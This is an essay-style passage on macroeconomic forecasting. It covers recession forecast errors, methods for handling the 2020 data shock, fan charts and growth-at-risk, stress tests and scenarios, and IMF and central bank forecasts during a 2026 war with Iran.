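Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani studied forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Counting each country separately, there were 153 years in which the economy shrank. In April of the year before, the average private forecaster had predicted only five of them. Official forecasts were almost identical to private ones.

This is less bad than it sounds, because a forecaster can think a recession much more likely than usual and still forecast growth. Recessions occurred in about one year in ten. Suppose an economy grows by 3% in a normal year and shrinks by 3% in a recession. If a forecaster thought the chance of a recession had quadrupled, from 10% to 40%, their average forecast would still be growth of 0.6%, and the most likely outcome would still be growth of 3%. To predict a recession with a single number, a forecaster has to think it about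 as likely as not, and there is rarely enough evidence for that a year ahead.

But An, Jalles and Loungani also found that forecasters underestimated the depth of recessions until the year was almost over, when plenty of evidence was available. Forecasters revised their forecasts faster in recession years than in others, though not fast enough. They missed strong booms too, which suggests they are slow to accept surprising news, good or bad.

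In *Why Are Recessions So Hard to Predict?*, Philadelphia Fed economist Drautzburg (2019) notes that the median American forecaster expected growth of 2.5% over the next year when the 2001 recession began, and 2.2% just before the much deeper recession that began at the end of 2007. He attributes this poor record to random shocks, which most economists think cause such downturns. In 1927 Eugen Slutsky showed that adding up random numbers, such as the last digits of winning lottery numbers, can produce waves that look very much like booms and recessions.

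A running total of the last ten digits shows why. Each total shares nine digits with the one before, so high totals tend to follow high totals, although every digit is random. Someone who has seen all the digits so far knows which ones will drop out, so they can predict 90% of the variance in the next total and half of the variance five steps ahead, but nothing ten steps ahead. If economies work like this, forecasters should do reasonably well over the next few months and badly over a year or two, even with a perfect model.

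However, which events count as random depends on the model. Drautzburg and Harald Uhlig extended a standard model to include the gap between the interest rates that companies and the government pay. Shocks to this gap accounted for the fall in growth at the start of the 2007–2009 recession, and including it can significantly improve such models' forecasts. A model without the gap would have attributed the same fall to some other unexplained shock. This is a reason to be cautious when economists call recessions unpredictable by nature, particularly as credit booms give some warning of financial crises.

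### What to do with the data of 2020

Data from an outside shock can spoil later forecasts. American employers cut about 20 million jobs in April 2020, roughly a hundred times the usual monthly change. Economists usually estimate equations by least squares, in which a month's influence grows roughly with the square of its distance from the average. April 2020 would therefore count for as much as 10,000 ordinary months, or more than 800 years of data. An equation that predicts each month's change from the previous month's would mostly describe what happened in May 2020.

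Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song left out the worst months when they estimated their model of the American economy. Its forecasts were poor for the second quarter of 2020, but after that they were about as good as those of professional forecasters. Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri kept the data but let shocks be much larger than usual in March, April and May 2020 and shrink gradually after that. If April's shocks are a hundred times the normal size, their method divides that month's data by a hundred, so it has about the same influence as any other month.

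Lenza and Primiceri found that leaving out the extreme months was acceptable for estimating how the economy works but not for forecasting, because it greatly understated the uncertainty. In June 2020, a forecaster who had deleted the spring data would have given a range suitable for a normal summer. Both methods also assume that the old relationships would return once the shocks had passed, so neither helps if the pandemic permanently changed how people work or set prices.

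Forecasters also have to choose whether to include shocks when they measure their own accuracy. The Bank of England's typical error for growth one year ahead was 5.1 percentage points in 2015–2025, which includes the pandemic. It was 0.5 points in 2015–2019 and 1.5 in 2022–2025. The smaller figures are a better guide to the Bank's accuracy in most years, but the larger one is more useful for judging how wrong a forecast could be.

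### Ranges, stress tests and scenarios

A single-number forecast gives no information about unlikely outcomes, so forecasters have developed several ways to add to it or replace it. In 1996 the Bank of England began publishing fan charts of inflation, in which shaded bands spread out from the central forecast and should contain the outcome nine times in ten. The Bank based the width of the bands partly on past errors and partly on its committee's judgement. Past errors are a poor guide when conditions change. A fan based only on the errors of 2015–2019 would have extended about one percentage point either side of the forecast a year ahead, but the typical error after 2021 was nearly four points.

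Another method lets the range depend on current conditions. Economists use quantile regression to estimate growth-at-risk, the growth rate that an economy has only a small chance, usually 5%, of falling below. Ordinary regression fits a line through the average outcome, while quantile regression can fit a line with about 5% of outcomes below it. To find that line, the economist assigns a penalty of 0.95 for each point by which an outcome falls below the line and 0.05 for each point above it, then chooses the line with the lowest total penalty. If more than 5% of outcomes lay below the line, lowering it would reduce the total, and if fewer did, raising it would.

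Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone applied this to American data in 2019. They found that when borrowing became harder, the worst plausible outcomes for growth got much worse, while the best ones barely changed. A forecaster can use this result to warn that an economy has become fragile without knowing what shock might come. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) compared similar estimates with the Bank's fan charts. The fan charts had been fairly well calibrated for inflation but less so for growth, and the regressions did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. But forty years of quarterly data contain only eight quarters in the worst 5%, and most of those may come from two or three recessions.

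In a stress test, a regulator describes a severe recession, and banks calculate whether they would survive it. Nobody has to estimate how likely the recession is, but the regulator has to decide how bad it should be. In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published a test scenario in which American unemployment rose to 10%. Actual unemployment was almost 15% by April. The large banks survived, partly because the government supported their borrowers. A regulator can avoid choosing the size of a shock by working backwards and asking what it would take to ruin a bank. A bank with assets of $1,000 and debts of $800 fails if its assets lose more than a fifth of their value, whatever the cause.

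Forecasters apply the same idea to the whole economy with scenarios, which are forecasts of what would follow if a stated event happened. A set of scenarios without probabilities is hard to prove wrong, since one of them will usually be close to the outcome. The ECB partly avoided this problem in June 2026 by taking energy prices for its scenarios from options, whose prices partly reflect how likely traders think large movements are. Its adverse scenario used the energy price that traders gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, and its severe scenario used a price with a one-in-twenty chance. These probabilities are rough because option prices also include a risk premium.

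The ECB (2026) assumed an average oil price of $96.90 for 2026, with a 90% chance, based on options data, that it would be between about $72 and $140. In the severe scenario, euro area inflation reached 5.3% in 2027, compared with 2.3% in the main forecast. ECB staff assumed the same interest rates in every scenario, although the bank would probably have raised them in the severe one, so the 5.3% figure was not a prediction of what would happen after such a shock.

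### The Bernanke review

After the forecasting errors of 2021 and 2022, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In his report, published in April 2024, he found that the Bank's forecasts had deteriorated about as much as those of other large central banks. He still recommended extensive changes, including replacing outdated software, publishing more scenarios, and dropping fan charts, which he thought had weak foundations and gave the public little information that the Bank could not convey more directly. He also asked staff to identify large errors, particularly those that did not come from unexpected changes in the usual conditioning assumptions. This check is close to the rerun test, and the Bank's report of January 2026 is part of its response to his review.

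The Bank's COMPASS model now treats energy in more detail, and staff have a new model for global export prices. They also assume that interest rates affect the economy sooner than they previously thought. The central forecast used to be the committee's best collective judgement, but now it only has to be a baseline that a majority finds reasonable. Staff present it alongside other scenarios and alternative paths for interest rates.

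The war with Iran tested these changes within months. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026) had predicted that inflation would fall to around 2% from April. Reuters (2026) reported that the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios at the end of April. Even in the least inflationary scenario, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year. According to the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report April 2026* (2026), the committee voted by eight to one to keep its interest rate at 3.75%, which shows that it could make a decision without agreeing on a forecast. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) again included a central projection, together with scenarios.

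Publishing only scenarios makes it harder to judge afterwards whether the Bank was right. But in April a central forecast would have depended mostly on a guess about how long the war would last, and Bank staff have no special knowledge of that.

### The war with Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the Strait of Hormuz closed to most shipping. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had been about to raise its growth forecast. It had to publish new figures in April, while the fighting continued.

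The IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026) called its main projection a "reference forecast". This projection assumed that the war would last a few more weeks and that exports from the region would return to normal by the middle of the year. The IMF (2026) added an adverse and a severe scenario in case the war went on longer. The table shows these projections with the forecasts made before and after them.

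| IMF forecast | World growth in 2026 | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3.3% | No war |
| April, if there had been no war | 3.4% | No war |
| April, reference | 3.1% | A short war, with oil averaging $82 |
| April, adverse | 2.5% | A longer disruption, with oil averaging about $100 |
| April, severe | About 2% | Disruption into 2027, with oil at twice the price assumed in January |
| July | 3.0% | The war winds down in mid-July, with oil averaging $78 |
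| October | 3.1% | A longer war, with oil above $100 |

The January forecast was wrong about whether there would be a war. The risk was already known, since a public forecasting site had carried a question about American strikes on Iran since 2 January. But such a risk barely changes a central forecast. If the IMF had put the chance of a war at 20% and expected it to reduce growth by half a point, its average forecast would have fallen by only 0.1 points. The miss mattered more for inflation. In June the ECB calculated that its year-old forecast of second-quarter inflation would prove about 1.5 points too low.

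The reference forecast underestimated how long the war would last. The IMF based its energy prices on futures prices from 10 March, when traders expected a short war. By the time the IMF published the forecast on 14 April, its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said the world was already between the reference forecast and the adverse scenario.

For a while the reference forecast seemed right. Swagath (2026), in *Brent crude falls after US and Iran agree on Strait of Hormuz*, reported a mid-June deal to end the fighting and reopen the strait. The Straits Times' *Oil back to pre-war levels, as US reassures Gulf allies* (2026) described shipping as close to normal by 25 June. Two weeks later, in its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), the IMF judged the risks more balanced than in April and lowered its assumption for oil.

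Then the fighting resumed. In August, Iran was still drawing up conditions for reopening the strait, according to Al-Monitor's *Oil prices fall after Iran steps up truce efforts* (2026). In September, the Irish Examiner's *IMF* (2026) reported that both sides had escalated their attacks and that the war had widened in Yemen. The IMF had therefore twice assumed too short a war.

The lengths of past wars would have been a better guide. The estimate described earlier, made on this war's 74th day, had a very wide range, but its median end date was mid-November. The war was still on in October, on day 227, although the lull in June makes it debatable whether this was one war or two.

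Errors about the war's effect are harder to identify. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reported that in October the IMF expected growth of 3.1% for the year, the same as in its April reference forecast, which had assumed a much shorter war and cheaper oil. If growth does turn out to be 3.1%, the April forecast will have been accurate because two errors cancelled out.

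We can roughly estimate their size. In April the IMF estimated that the adverse scenario would reduce growth by 0.6 points from the reference forecast. If something like that scenario happened and the estimate was right, an unexpected boost must have added about 0.6 points. The IMF attributes the improvement since July largely to investment in artificial intelligence. But it had already counted on a technology boom in April, so only investment beyond what it expected then can explain the boost.

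Alternatively, the war may have done less damage than the IMF expected. Besides expensive oil, the adverse scenario assumed that people would come to expect higher inflation and that companies would pay more to borrow, but these effects may have been smaller than assumed. Oil was also cheap in January, February and late June, so its average price for the year may end up below $100. The IMF could separate these explanations by rerunning its April forecast with the actual paths of technology investment, borrowing costs and oil supply. Using the oil price instead of supply would be less reliable, because strong investment also raises demand for oil, and so its price.

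Forecasters have overestimated the damage from other recent shocks. In late 2022 the Bank of England predicted a long fall in output that did not happen. Gas prices fell faster than it had assumed, and its staff now also believe that high energy prices reduce output less than their models implied. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, the ECB and other forecasters cut their growth forecasts for the euro area by too much. Three cases are too few to establish a general bias, and forecasters underestimated how long inflation would last after 2021.

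The IMF seems to have done better at predicting which countries would suffer most. In April it cut its forecast of total growth over 2026 and 2027 by 0.5 points for poor countries that import energy, and by 0.2 points for rich ones. In October it attributed its higher forecast to the resilience of rich economies and warned that poor countries were still vulnerable, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026).
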